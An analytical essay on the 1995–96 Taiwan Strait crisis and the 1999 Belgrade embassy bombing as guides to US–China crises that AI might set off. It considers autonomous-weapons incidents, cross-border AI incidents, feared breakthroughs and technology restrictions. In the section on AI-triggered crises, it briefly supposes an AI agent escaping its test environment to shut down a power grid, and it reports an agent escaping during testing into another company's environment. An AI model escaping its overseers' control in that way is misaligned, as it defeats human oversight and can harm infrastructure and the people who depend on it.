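# US–China crises since 1995 as a guide to managing a crisis set off by AI

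## What is being compared, and why it matters

The United States and China have been through three serious confrontations since 1995: a standoff over Taiwan in 1995–96, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision of a US EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. None led to war. Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar writing for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2008), called these the most prominent crises between the two countries since the Cold War. They are still the usual evidence for how the two governments behave under pressure.

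People who write policy proposals already assume that the history of US–China crises since 1995 can help predict how a confrontation set off by artificial intelligence (AI) would go. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend standing talks on AI modelled on the format of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. They find the precedent fairly encouraging: the two governments can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the agenda is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, had earlier drawn a more pessimistic lesson from the same years. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the 1999 bombing and the 2001 collision went unanswered, which is one of their reasons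 for wanting a separate, civilian-run channel for AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Its designers will have to decide how much of the older history applies.

### Crises and near crises

Scholars define "crisis" more strictly than journalists and politicians, who use the word for almost any period of tension between the US and China. *Managing Sino-American Crises* (Swaine, Zhang and Cohen, 2006) collects studies by academics from both countries and by officials who took part in past confrontations. Its introduction, Swaine's *Understanding the Historical Record*, gives three conditions for a political-military crisis: the dispute touches the parties' core interests, they feel they must act soon, and the outcome could greatly help or harm each side's interests,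 with military conflict among the possible results.

A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see important interests at stake, limited time and a real chance of military conflict. A near crisis also involves urgency and conflicting interests, but no realistic chance of military conflict. Either can begin with an accident, a deliberate act or a third party's actions.

By this standard, Swaine ranks 1995–96 as a full crisis and both 1999 and 2001 as near crises. He adds that many US officials apparently saw even 1995–96 as something less than a full crisis.

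The ranking affects what anyone can infer from the peaceful outcomes. If a near crisis is by definition a confrontation with no realistic chance of fighting, we learn little from the fact that 1999 and 2001 ended without fighting. The same problem is easier to see in the statistics. In *Near crises in world politics*, Iakhnis and James (2019) compiled 86 near crises from 1918 to 2015, including the 2001 collision, which they call "Hainan Island". They admitted only cases that never grew into crises, and on their scale of violence a near crisis cannot be coded as full-scale war. The absence of wars among the 86 cases therefore only reflects how they built the list. The embassy bombing is not on it. That may mean little, since they concede that mild cases are easy to miss, but it suggests that careful people can classify the same events differently.

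Swaine defines a full crisis by what the parties know or believe about the danger of war, but a near crisis by whether war was realistically possible. Iakhnis and James use belief for both. They define a near crisis as one in which a government perceives a threat and a shortage of time, but no heightened probability of military hostilities. The difference hardly matters for the three historical cases, but it could matter a good deal for AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes how one government might mistake an erroneous warning, or a cyber operation that an AI system carried out unintentionally, for a deliberate attack. Neither government wants a war in these scenarios, but one that believes it is under attack may retaliate, which would make war a real possibility whatever the facts were at the start. Belief therefore seems the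 better test when the two disagree.

A newer definition broadens the term in another way. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a 2026 manual for American officials that grew out of a project Swaine helped to lead, keeps the threatened interests and the time pressure. Its last condition, however, is a heightened probability of military conflict "or major political-economic damage to the nation", so a cutoff of advanced chips could count as a crisis even if no military forces moved. There is a case for the change, given how much economic harm the two countries can now do each other. But it puts a trade fight and a missile standoff in the same category, which makes the new definition poorly suited to estimating the danger of war, and the 2006 definition is better for that purpose.

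Crisis management means lowering the risk of escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation) without settling the underlying dispute. The 1996 Taiwan crisis, for example, ended with the Taiwan question unresolved. According to Swaine, crisis management is hard because a government has to show resolve without provoking the other side into escalating, while also showing willingness to compromise without looking weak and inviting further pressure. He counts it as successful when the parties avoid the worst case and defuse some part of the crisis, above all the possibility of fighting, while still protecting their core interests. A government that avoids war by giving up something vital has not managed the crisis well by this standard. Crisis management also assumes, as the Quincy manual points out, that neither side is deliberately seeking a war.

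### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that someone has judged similar enough to count. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao 2026) explains the idea with a doctor and an alarmingly pale patient. A good doctor first considers how often patients of similar age, blood pressure, history and symptoms turn out to have the feared condition, before weighing what is peculiar about this one. A doctor who compared the patient with the whole population would worry too little, while one who looked only at the patient's face might worry too much.

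The choice of reference class can raise the estimated chance of war from almost zero to an alarming level. For a randomly chosen pair of countries in any year, the chance is close to zero, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. Rao therefore starts from the International Crisis Behavior project, a long-running academic dataset that includes a case only when leaders perceive a serious threat, have limited time and face a real possibility of hostilities. Of the crises since 1945 in that dataset, 17 percent reached full-scale war. Roughly a quarter more involved serious clashes, about a third involved minor ones, and the remaining quarter or so passed without violence.

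The choice of cases matters just as much for the United States and China. A count that starts in 1995 has three crises and no wars. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* starts in 1949, so its list of major crises includes Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other for nearly three years. Counting all crises worldwide since 1945 gives Rao's figure of 17 percent. These results differ because each depends on a different judgment about which past crises are relevantly like the next one, and that judgment has to be argued for because no dataset can settle it. The argument is harder to make when the next crisis begins with an AI system, since it is unclear whether the resemblance that counts is in the two governments, their weapons or the trigger.

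### Whether crises become wars, and how well governments handle them

How often crises turn into wars and how well the governments handled them are separate questions, though they are often confused. The absence of war doesn't prove that the governments managed these crises well, because a badly handled crisis can end peacefully when neither side has much reason to fight. It is also possible for a crisis to go wrong despite good management.

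Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, offer a way to pull the two apart. They study how smaller wars might draw in great powers, and they break the probability of a great-power war into factors that multiply. The last two factors carry over to any crisis:

chance of war = (chance of strong pressure to escalate) × (1 − chance that leaders defuse it)

A hypothetical example shows why this is useful. Suppose half of all crises come under strong pressure to escalate and leaders defuse 98 percent of those, so that one crisis in a hundred ends in war. The rate is the same if only one crisis in fifty comes under such pressure and leaders defuse half of those. An observer with three cases, or even thirty, would most likely see no wars and could not tell which scenario was real. But if leaders lost their ability to defuse crises, perhaps because events moved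 too fast, half of all crises would end in war in the first scenario, compared with one in fifty in the second.

Kempkey and colleagues think the Cold War was much more like the first world. Small wars never escalated into direct war between the superpowers, and they attribute this to management that succeeded, sometimes barely, despite continuously high risk. In their view, that management relied on communication between the two sides, hours in which to decide, some slack between the great powers and the forces they backed, and a shared recognition of nuclear red lines. They expect AI to raise the pressure to escalate while weakening these supports. Whether they are right about the Cold War is a question for historians. Evidence about management has to come from what officials knew, said and did at the time, because the superpowers would also have avoided direct war if the underlying risk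 had been low.

Not all the contributors to the 2006 volume were impressed on that point. Kurt Campbell and Richard Weitz titled their chapter on the embassy bombing "Evidence of Crisis Management?", and Robert Suettinger put quotation marks around both "Management" and "Crises" in the title of his chapter on American conduct in the Taiwan Strait, according to the Carnegie Endowment's table of contents for the book.

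A crisis can do lasting harm even if it doesn't lead to war. *Avoiding the Abyss* argues that the 1995–96 crisis helped lay the groundwork for the Chinese military buildup of the following decades. If so, a confrontation that any tally of wars would count as peaceful also left the two countries better armed for the next one. Swaine similarly argues that near crises can damage relations and in some cases make a later full crisis more likely.

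### Four kinds of AI-triggered crisis

An AI-triggered crisis is a US–China crisis whose immediate cause is an AI system's action, an AI capability or a government's move against AI technology. The Quincy manual expects a serious crisis to arise most probably over Taiwan, and it warns that AI tools could shorten decision times and give leaders false confidence in the output of their machines. A Taiwan crisis that AI made worse in these ways would fall outside this definition, though many of the same worries apply.

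At least four kinds of event or belief could start an AI-triggered crisis. The examples are hypothetical.

1. **Autonomous-weapons incident:** an accident or clash involving an autonomous military system. For example, a Chinese uncrewed aircraft steering itself over the South China Sea hits a US patrol plane and kills the crew.
2. **Cross-border AI incident:** an AI-enabled cyberattack, or an AI system acting outside its developer's control across a border. For example, an AI agent under test at an American company breaks out of its test environment and shuts down part of a Chinese city's power grid.
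3. **Feared breakthrough:** one side's belief that the other is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. For example, US intelligence agencies conclude that a Chinese laboratory is weeks from a system that could disable American defences, and the president considers sabotaging it.
4. **Technology restriction:** a government move against the other side's AI companies, chips or models. For example, Washington imposes sanctions on China's leading AI developers and Beijing responds by banning American models throughout its economy.

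The autonomous-weapons incident is the closest of these to the 2001 collision, since it also involves a collision, a known location and perhaps a death. The new difficulty would be working out whether anyone had decided to do it. That is part of attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event and whether it was deliberate.

In a cross-border AI incident, the whole problem could be working out who was responsible. An AI incident is a single harmful or alarming event involving an AI system, and it may never become a crisis. Elmgren and Koh reserve "crisis" for events that endanger life or property and demand an urgent, large-scale response. Xiao mentions an incident that did not become a crisis, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese developer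 Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao takes the episode as an argument for cooperation. If one country's agent had escaped into the other's power grid, the incident would have been easier to mistake for an attack.

A crisis over a feared breakthrough could start without any incident. The motive is preventive, meaning that one side acts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Kempkey and colleagues see a milder form of this reasoning in smaller wars, where commanders might rush AI systems into use because they assume that moving early would bring a decisive military advantage. None of the three crises since 1995 began this way, so they are least useful as a guide to this kind of crisis.

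Technology restrictions, by contrast, are already routine. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the United States already restricted exports of some advanced AI chips to China and was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). It also reported that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models. Xiao adds that the US Treasury secretary floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that Alibaba barred internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor. Xiao fears a cycle of escalation, but these moves have so far carried no realistic chance of military conflict, so they are near crises at most.

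Rao's figures give a rough sense of how much the opening event might matter. Among crises since 1945, about 61 percent of those that began with a violent act went on to serious clashes or full-scale war, compared with about 23 percent of those that began with verbal, political or economic acts. A fatal autonomous-weapons incident would seem to belong with the violent openings. A technology restriction would seem to belong with the economic ones, but only if leaders already saw a real possibility of hostilities, which they usually do not with restrictions. A cyberattack that causes a blackout is harder to place. A feared breakthrough has no opening act to classify, so how much leaders think is at stake may be more relevant. When they saw the threat as existential, about 69 percent of crises reached serious clashes or war, against 37 percent when they thought less was at stake.

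The four can also overlap. In November 2026 a string of outages hit American airlines, banks and software companies. Skinner (2026) reported in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* that officials had found no evidence of malicious action. A government that already believed its rival was close to a breakthrough might have been slower to accept that finding.

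## The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis

The Taiwan Strait crisis began after the United States granted a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. It is the only one of the three confrontations that Swaine ranks as a full crisis, so it should be the most useful for understanding the danger of war.

Taiwan has had a government separate from the mainland's since 1949. China regards the island as its territory and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Since 1979 the United States has kept official relations with Beijing and unofficial ones with Taiwan, and it "acknowledges" the Chinese position on the island without endorsing it. This arrangement, known as the one-China policy, rests partly on three joint communiqués. It gave all three sides the minimum they needed, according to *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders, 2022), a study for the US National Defense University.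 Gunness and Saunders interviewed 17 former American officials, intelligence officers and academics, and 12 of their counterparts in Taiwan.

### The visa and the Cornell speech

Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, wanted more international standing for the island. In 1994 an institute funded by his party hired a Washington lobbying firm for $4.5 million over three years, and the firm campaigned to get Lee a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that such a visa would be inconsistent with unofficial relations with Taiwan. In May the Senate voted 97–1 for the visit and the House backed it unanimously. The White House approved the visa on 22 May. The political scientist Robert Ross, who interviewed American officials and Chinese policy advisers, argues in *The 1995–96 Taiwan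 Strait Confrontation* (2000) that Clinton was giving way to Congress and had not rethought American interests.

The reversal hurt Chinese diplomats as well as Christopher. The diplomats had told their leaders that Washington would refuse Lee a visa, so they lost credibility at home. Christopher had warned Qian that support for a visa was growing in Congress, but according to Ross, he never suggested that the policy might change.

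The State Department wanted a quiet alumni visit. Taiwan's office in Washington handed over the text of Lee's speech only the day before, too late for changes, and at Cornell in June Lee spoke repeatedly of the "Republic of China on Taiwan". China cancelled a visit by its defence minister, suspended talks on arms proliferation and human rights, and on 16 June recalled its ambassador. What alarmed Chinese leaders was the trend that the visit seemed to confirm, after a large sale of American fighter planes to Taiwan in 1992 and an upgrade of unofficial contacts in 1994. (Whether fear of a trend amounts to a preventive motive is a separate question.)

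Accounts differ on how far this was a misunderstanding. Gunness and Saunders think the visa surprised Chinese leaders because they had a poor grasp of democratic politics. Ross thinks they understood that Congress had forced Clinton's decision, but cared about the policy and not its source. Both views could be right about different months. On 13 July Henry Kissinger and three other prominent Americans, just back from Beijing, met Clinton in the Oval Office. According to the declassified note of the meeting, the Clinton Library's *Memorandum of Conversation between POTUS and Henry Kissinger* (2026), Kissinger said he had told his hosts that the visa was a political decision and not a strategic shift. They had answered that even if this were true, nobody could control a sequence leading to independence once it had started. Premier Li Peng had asked him whether the United States saw China as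 an enemy. Clinton complained that his administration tried to allow for China's domestic politics, but that China did not do the same for the United States. John Whitehead, a former deputy secretary of state, worried that the Chinese might now feel free to break the communiqués themselves by taking Taiwan.

By mid-July, a week before China fired the first missile, its leaders had heard the American explanation and it had not satisfied them, so better communication would not have settled the dispute.

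### Missile tests and a summit

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), gave the leadership several options. Missile tests were not the most aggressive of them, according to a declassified US intelligence report that Gunness and Saunders cite. But the PLA had little chance of winning a war across the strait, and missiles were among the few means of pressure it could use at short notice. On 18 July China announced a closure area about 80 miles northeast of Taiwan, and between 21 and 24 July the PLA fired six short-range ballistic missiles into it.

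Chinese leaders wanted the tests to show Washington that Taiwan was a question of war and peace, and to show voters in Taiwan the consequences of supporting Lee. American officials read the tests mainly as a warning to Taiwan, and partly as an attempt by President Jiang Zemin to protect himself from hardliners. In public, they said only that the tests did not contribute to peace and stability. Taiwan put its forces on alert without moving troops, then held its own missile and naval exercises.

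At this stage Washington wanted to repair the relationship. On 29 July Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, and Laura Tyson, Clinton's economic adviser, wrote to the president that relations were in trouble but not collapsing, because China had taken no irreversible step. They proposed telling the Chinese that future visits by Taiwan's leaders would be rare, without ruling them out (Clinton Library, 2026). They were prepared to leave Beijing dissatisfied ("So be it") if it insisted on a complete ban.

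In Brunei on 1 August, Christopher handed Qian a letter from Clinton to Jiang. Clinton wrote that he had resisted and would keep resisting calls for an independent Taiwan or a separate seat for it at the United Nations. The letter set no limit on visits, but Christopher told Qian orally that future visits would be personal, unofficial and rare. Qian understandably thought this insufficient, since Christopher's last spoken assurance about visits had held for about a month.

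China held more exercises from 15 to 25 August, with at least 59 naval ships. Chinese officials pressed for a fourth communiqué that would restrict visits and commit Washington to opposing Taiwan's independence, but the Americans refused. Clinton and Jiang still met in New York on 24 October, Clinton repeated the assurances, and China's ambassador returned to Washington. Gunness and Saunders suggest that people might remember the crisis as ending there if China had not fired more missiles the following March.

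Accounts differ on how satisfied China's leaders were. According to Gunness and Saunders, Qian claims in his memoir that an American envoy offered firmer restrictions in August and that these basically met China's concerns. Ross concludes from his interviews that the leadership had only shelved the matter until its leverage improved, and wanted calm with Washington while it tried to influence Taiwan's coming elections. American officials believed the visa dispute was over.

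### American silence in the autumn

Between 31 October and 23 November the PLA rehearsed a landing on Dongshan Island with 17,000 troops and about 300 vessels. The exercise was apparently timed for Taiwan's legislative elections on 2 December. Lee's party barely kept its majority, and a newer party that leaned towards unification did well. Chinese leaders appear to have judged the exercises a success.

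The Clinton administration said almost nothing in public because, according to Ross's interviews, officials had come to see that the White House had helped cause the trouble by failing to keep its pledges. They also thought China needed to vent its anger, and they did not mind Taiwan learning that provocation has consequences. China's leaders took the silence as indifference to both their threats and their demands, and decided that their next round had to be more provocative. Washington's restraint gave Beijing a reason to escalate because nobody had explained it, although restraint is usually good advice in a crisis.

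The private signals weren't much clearer. When a Chinese analyst asked Joseph Nye, a senior Pentagon official visiting Beijing in November, how the United States would respond to an attack on Taiwan, Nye said it would depend on the circumstances. On 19 December the carrier *Nimitz* sailed through the Taiwan Strait, the first American carrier to do so since 1979. Officials told Ross that the ship was avoiding bad weather and that they believed the Chinese had not noticed. Taiwan's government publicised the passage in late January, which made it a sign of American backing that the administration had not intended. That month the administration also let Taiwan's vice president stop over in the United States. It called the stopover routine, but China protested.

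### March 1996

In January Jiang ordered large exercises to coincide with Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, on 23 March. More than 100,000 troops gathered in Fujian, the province facing the island. In late February General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Clinton on responses to various degrees of Chinese aggression, up to the possible use of nuclear weapons. Several participants remember Clinton saying, "We've got to do all we can to avoid this."

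In early March China announced closure areas off Taiwan's two largest ports, Keelung in the north and Kaohsiung in the south. The northern area was barely twenty miles from Keelung. Chinese analysts told Ross that the leadership had concluded after study that more distant targets would have no effect. The PLA fired three missiles early on 8 March and a fourth on 13 March.

When China fired the first missiles, it was still 7 March in Washington, where Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, was visiting for talks arranged earlier. Defense Secretary William Perry joined Lake and Christopher for dinner with Liu that evening. Perry told him that military action against Taiwan would have grave consequences, and that the United States had more than enough force to protect its interests in the region. Liu said that China had no intention of attacking, but the Americans were unsure whether to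 believe him.

Lake spent the next day with Liu, discussing overall American policy towards China. Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, draws on the recollection of China's ambassador at the time and reports that the Chinese were especially interested in Lake's account of how the administration planned to improve relations. Choong (2022), of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, credits the Washington meetings with establishing the boundaries of what each side would do. That seems half right, because Liu's assurance turned out to be true but many Chinese leaders were surprised by what the Americans did next.

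Perry wanted to send a carrier group through the strait. Shalikashvili and the Pacific commander, Admiral Joseph Prueher, thought this needlessly provocative. That weekend the senior officials agreed instead to send two carrier groups to waters near Taiwan, outside the strait. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Show Colors in Waters Near Taiwan* reported that Clinton had ordered the *Nimitz* and six other warships from the Persian Gulf to join the carrier *Independence*. It also reported that Liu was assuring senators that Beijing did not "want any trouble".

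The American carrier deployment was more conspicuous than threatening. The *Independence* carried more than 100 members of the press. The *Nimitz* sailed deliberately slowly, as the Chinese knew, and got no nearer than the waters around the Philippines. American intelligence had already concluded that China was staging a show of force, so the United States sent the carriers chiefly to protect its reputation. Officials feared that if they did nothing, China would be bolder next time and allies in Asia would doubt American commitments. According to Ross, some Chinese policymakers took the carriers as a deliberate humiliation, since China had already given assurances that it would not attack. China's leaders also feared that the deployment would embolden Lee.

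China continued with live-fire drills from 12 March and a landing exercise from 18 March, though bad weather reduced the scale of the landing exercise. It never used a closure zone east of Taiwan, which would have required firing missiles over the island. Ross thinks China held back because the earlier tests had achieved their purpose, because the carriers had made Chinese leaders more cautious, or both. It is therefore uncertain whether the carriers stopped an escalation.

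Lee won with 54 percent of the vote, and many observers thought Chinese attacks on him had helped. The PLA finished its exercises and stood down. Taiwan postponed a live-fire exercise on Mazu, an island close to the mainland, and Lee said he had no plans to travel. Lake went to Beijing in July, and in November the two presidents agreed to exchange state visits. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China Meeting Focuses on Getting Along* (1996) reported that by December Perry was holding talks with the defence minister whose trip China had cancelled in 1995. A presidential hotline and the maritime safety agreement followed in 1998.

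### Washington and Taipei

Gunness and Saunders found that the United States and Taiwan coordinated very little until the crisis was nearly over. The main diplomatic channel worked in Taipei, where the American representative could see anyone he wanted, although Lee mostly kept his thinking to himself. It worked badly in Washington because Winston Lord, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, blamed Taiwan's representative for the Cornell speech and refused to see him for some months. A second channel, through the Pentagon, dealt mostly with arms sales. It also brought one Taiwanese general to Washington, where he explained his forces' rules of engagement and a senior Pentagon official told him not to fire the first shot.

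Washington told Taipei about the carriers just before it told the press. On 11 March Samuel Berger, Lake's deputy, secretly met the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, Ding Mou-shih, in New York. Berger explained the deployment and asked Taiwan to cancel its planned exercises and avoid provoking Chinese hardliners. Ding agreed to delay them and asked for a carrier to stay after China's exercises ended. According to one American interviewee, the Chinese embassy knew the reason for the meeting and did not complain.

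The most dangerous gap in understanding between Washington and Taipei concerned some small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast. Taiwanese analysts once believed they had specific intelligence that China planned to seize one of them, Dongju. American analysts thought the PLA could take such an island overnight but would not consider it worth the risk. American policymakers paid the scenario little attention, but Taiwan's military took it seriously. Its orders were that a garrison under attack should fight back with full force while the others waited for instructions, and officials thought that losing territory might oblige Taiwan to try to retake it. Washington was trying to contain a crisis without properly understanding what would make its partner fight. This could have mattered a great deal if China had meant to use force, but Gunness and Saunders judge that it did little damage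 because China never meant to.

### Why it stopped where it did

The most basic reason the crisis ended without fighting is that both governments had limited aims. China wanted to change American policy and influence how Taiwanese people voted, and the United States wanted its commitments to be believed. Neither aim required taking territory or sinking a ship, and each side could decide it had done enough without the other admitting defeat.

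Wu gives openness much of the credit for keeping the crisis from escalating. China announced the dates, places and nature of its exercises, and privately assured Washington in March that they would stay around the Chinese island of Pingtan. The United States told China that the carriers would stay out of the strait. If the carriers had entered, Wu thinks China would very likely have felt obliged to respond, perhaps with more missiles or with submarines, and a chain of reactions might have followed. This is a fair account of March 1996, but it overstates China's openness the previous July, when China gave three days' public notice and did not directly notify Washington or Taipei. The March exercises also had a known end date, two days after the election, so officials who expected the pressure to lift by itself had less reason to force an end to it.

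American military superiority probably mattered more. China could not invade or blockade Taiwan, so analysts in Washington and Taipei could discount the worst interpretation of what they saw. The only American dissenter Gunness and Saunders mention, the national intelligence officer for warning, thought the PLA might try to close Taiwan's ports. Taiwan also had two well-placed spies in the PLA's logistics department, who passed on the plans for the exercises.

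These conditions are the hardest part of the case to transfer to a crisis that begins with AI. In 1996 officials inferred China's intentions from its capabilities, which they could judge by counting ships and landing craft. They would have much less evidence to go on if they feared a model in a rival's data centre. Officials in 1996 also knew who had fired the missiles and that the launches were deliberate.

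### The dispute over the result

Ross argues that both sides succeeded because they had different goals. Before March 1996, Clinton had given assurances about Taiwan privately. In 1997 his officials said publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, and Clinton said so himself in Shanghai in June 1998. When Lee described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" in 1999, Washington pressed him to back down. The United States kept its reputation, since Chinese policymakers now had to assume that it would almost certainly intervene if China attacked Taiwan.

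Jonathan Pollack, whom Choong cites, makes a similar case and adds that the crisis management was well "choreographed". That is hard to reconcile with a year in which the visa surprised the Chinese, American silence misled them and the carriers surprised them again. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Freedom and Security in U.S.-Taiwan Policy* presents the outcome as appeasement by a frightened administration that sacrificed Taiwan and rewarded Beijing with two summits. But Ross points out that Clinton's public statements did not change actual policy towards Taiwan. He thinks that both governments ended up content with the position they had held before the visa, and that the confrontation was therefore avoidable.

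However, Ross also reports that the carriers greatly reduced Chinese uncertainty about whether the United States would fight. If so, the two sides did not simply return to where they had been, because Chinese planners could act on what they had learned.

Gunness and Saunders say that the American carrier deployment convinced Chinese leaders to plan for American intervention in any future war over Taiwan, raise military budgets, and invest in weapons that would make intervention costly. Holmes also describes a Chinese effort since the crisis to put American naval forces in Asia at risk, though he sees it largely as a form of signalling. Ross had noticed the beginnings of this buildup by 2000. After the confrontation, China had opened talks to buy Russian destroyers and was placing more missiles opposite Taiwan. The Pentagon had made planning for war with China a priority.

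Ross and those who stress the buildup therefore agree on most of the facts but differ over how much weight to give the buildup. When Ross judged that Washington had gained more than it lost, much of the buildup was still to come. He also allowed that China's modernisation programme might have produced the same weapons anyway, and thought the crisis had affected their pace, quantity and quality. That claim is safer than saying the crisis caused the buildup, and it is close to the view of Gunness and Saunders, who say the crisis accelerated the programme. Even an acceleration was a serious setback for Washington, because American superiority had done much to keep the crisis contained, and the way the crisis ended gave China a strong reason to erode that superiority.

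## The 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision

As far as anyone has shown, no leader on either side wanted the embassy bombing of 1999 or the aircraft collision of 2001. In the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96, by contrast, leaders in Beijing ordered the missile tests and leaders in Washington sent the aircraft carriers. The bombing and the collision are therefore closer to an accident involving an AI system.

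The 2006 volume on Sino-American crises has an American and a Chinese chapter on each incident. Campbell and Weitz cover the US response to the bombing, and Wu Baiyi (a different scholar from Wu Xinbo) covers China's. Dennis Blair, the admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific in 2001, and David Bonfili wrote the American chapter on the collision. Zhang Tuosheng, one of the book's editors, wrote the Chinese chapter. Wu Xinbo draws on all four chapters in his USIP study.

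### Belgrade, May 1999

Relations were already poor that spring. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression of the Albanian majority in the province of Kosovo, and China objected that the United Nations had not authorised the campaign. Chinese newspapers compared Kosovo's separatists with those in Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan, as Dumbaugh (2000) noted in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a briefing for Congress. In April Clinton had rejected, at the last minute, the terms Premier Zhu Rongji brought to Washington for China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

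Shortly before midnight on 7 May, a B-2 bomber that had flown from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the embassy. They killed three journalists: Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency, and Xu Xinghu and his wife Zhu Ying of *Guangming Daily*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* lists 21 wounded; American counts range from 20 to 27. The UN Security Council met before dawn in New York at China's request. The Chinese representative still spoke of three missiles, two dead and two missing, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999).

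American officials apologised early but clumsily. James Sasser, the ambassador in Beijing, apologised to the Foreign Ministry on the morning of 8 May. That evening, Beijing time, the defence secretary and the director of the CIA said they deeply regretted the deaths. Clinton offered "regrets and condolences" to reporters in Oklahoma, then defended the air campaign and said that it was the Yugoslav government's ethnic cleansing that was barbaric. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright hand-delivered a letter to the Chinese embassy in Washington. Dumbaugh records that it extended "sincere apologies", but Wu reports that it also accused China of siding with the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević.

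Records of the American apologies differ. Wu quotes Clinton's 9 May letter to Jiang as expressing "apologies and sincere condolences", but in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) the same letter contains only regrets and condolences. Chinese media broadcast none of the American apologies until 11 May.

Wu thinks the Chinese reaction might have been very different if Clinton had promptly apologised in public, promised an investigation and punishment, and offered compensation. He cites Campbell and Weitz's judgement that White House officials probably underestimated how intensely China would respond. But when China's leaders met on the morning of 8 May, they already believed the bombing was intentional, so even a prompt apology for a mistake would probably have done little to change their reaction.

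The same belief shaped how the leaders handled the protests. They expected students to take to the streets and chose not to stop them. Jiang and Zhu had both staked their reputations on better relations with Washington, so neither could easily argue for a mild response. The authorities bused students to the American embassy, which made some of the anger look organised. Wu Baiyi describes the precautions as an effort to "prevent disorder and loss of control", since students on buses would not block the roads or attract crowds of laid-off workers on the way. The buses could have helped to organise the protests as well as prevent disorder.

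Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Beijing and five other cities. Crowds threw rocks at the American embassy and kept Sasser and his staff inside it for several days. In Chengdu protesters set fire to the consul general's residence, and in Guangzhou they tried to burn the consulate. The scale surprised the leadership. On the evening of 9 May Vice President Hu Jintao endorsed lawful protest on television and warned against disorder. According to Campbell and Weitz, from 10 May the police in Beijing let only groups with written permission protest at the embassy. The demonstrations were over two days later.

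On 10 May the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, gave Sasser four demands: an open and official apology, a thorough investigation, prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment of those responsible. The same day China postponed high-level military contacts and talks on arms control and the spread of weapons, and suspended its human rights dialogue with Washington. It later stopped American warships from visiting Hong Kong. Clinton met the first demand within hours. At the start of a White House event on youth violence, he told the Chinese people and their leaders, "I apologize, I regret this."

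Clinton had also tried to telephone Jiang over the presidential hotline on 9 May, but Chinese officials declined to arrange the call. Jiang spoke to him on 14 May, after American missions in China had flown their flags at half-mast and Clinton had signed a book of condolence. Dumbaugh reports that Stanley Roth, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told the Senate that the delay was "inexplicable", but Jiang seems to have had reasons to wait. He would have gained little from a call before Washington had begun to meet China's demands, and refusing one did him no harm, because China faced no further attack that a call might have prevented.

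### The explanation that Beijing rejected

Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, went to Beijing in mid-June with officials from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Pickering (1999) explained in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* that the intended target was the headquarters of Yugoslavia's military procurement directorate. American officers had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed exact coordinates for satellite-guided bombs, and none of their three maps showed the building.

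An intelligence officer in Washington therefore estimated the directorate's position with a method soldiers use to navigate on the ground. He marked three buildings whose addresses he knew, about a mile to the east, and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. He then wrongly assumed that the numbers ran the same way along both streets. The building he picked was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

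Two kinds of check should have caught this. The first was a set of databases, including a list of buildings that pilots must not hit, but every database still had the embassy at the address across the city that it had left in 1996. The second was a review of the target by military staffs in Europe and at the Pentagon. They considered the building's military value, how best to attack it and the risk to its neighbours, but nobody asked whether it was the right building. One intelligence officer suspected that it was not the directorate, though he did not know it was an embassy. He missed some phone calls, others failed to follow up, and he was still checking when the bombs fell.

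Chinese officials rejected this account for five reasons. They said the United States must have known where the embassy was, and that it plainly knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade. They found it illogical to aim bombs with a method meant for soldiers on foot. They added that American databases are updated often and keep targets apart from protected sites, and that it was inconceivable for the whole review to have missed the error. All five objections rest on a high opinion of American competence. Pickering had also conceded facts that made the account harder to believe: the embassy's address was in the phone book, American diplomats had visited the building, and a 1997 report gave the right address, but nobody had entered it in the database.

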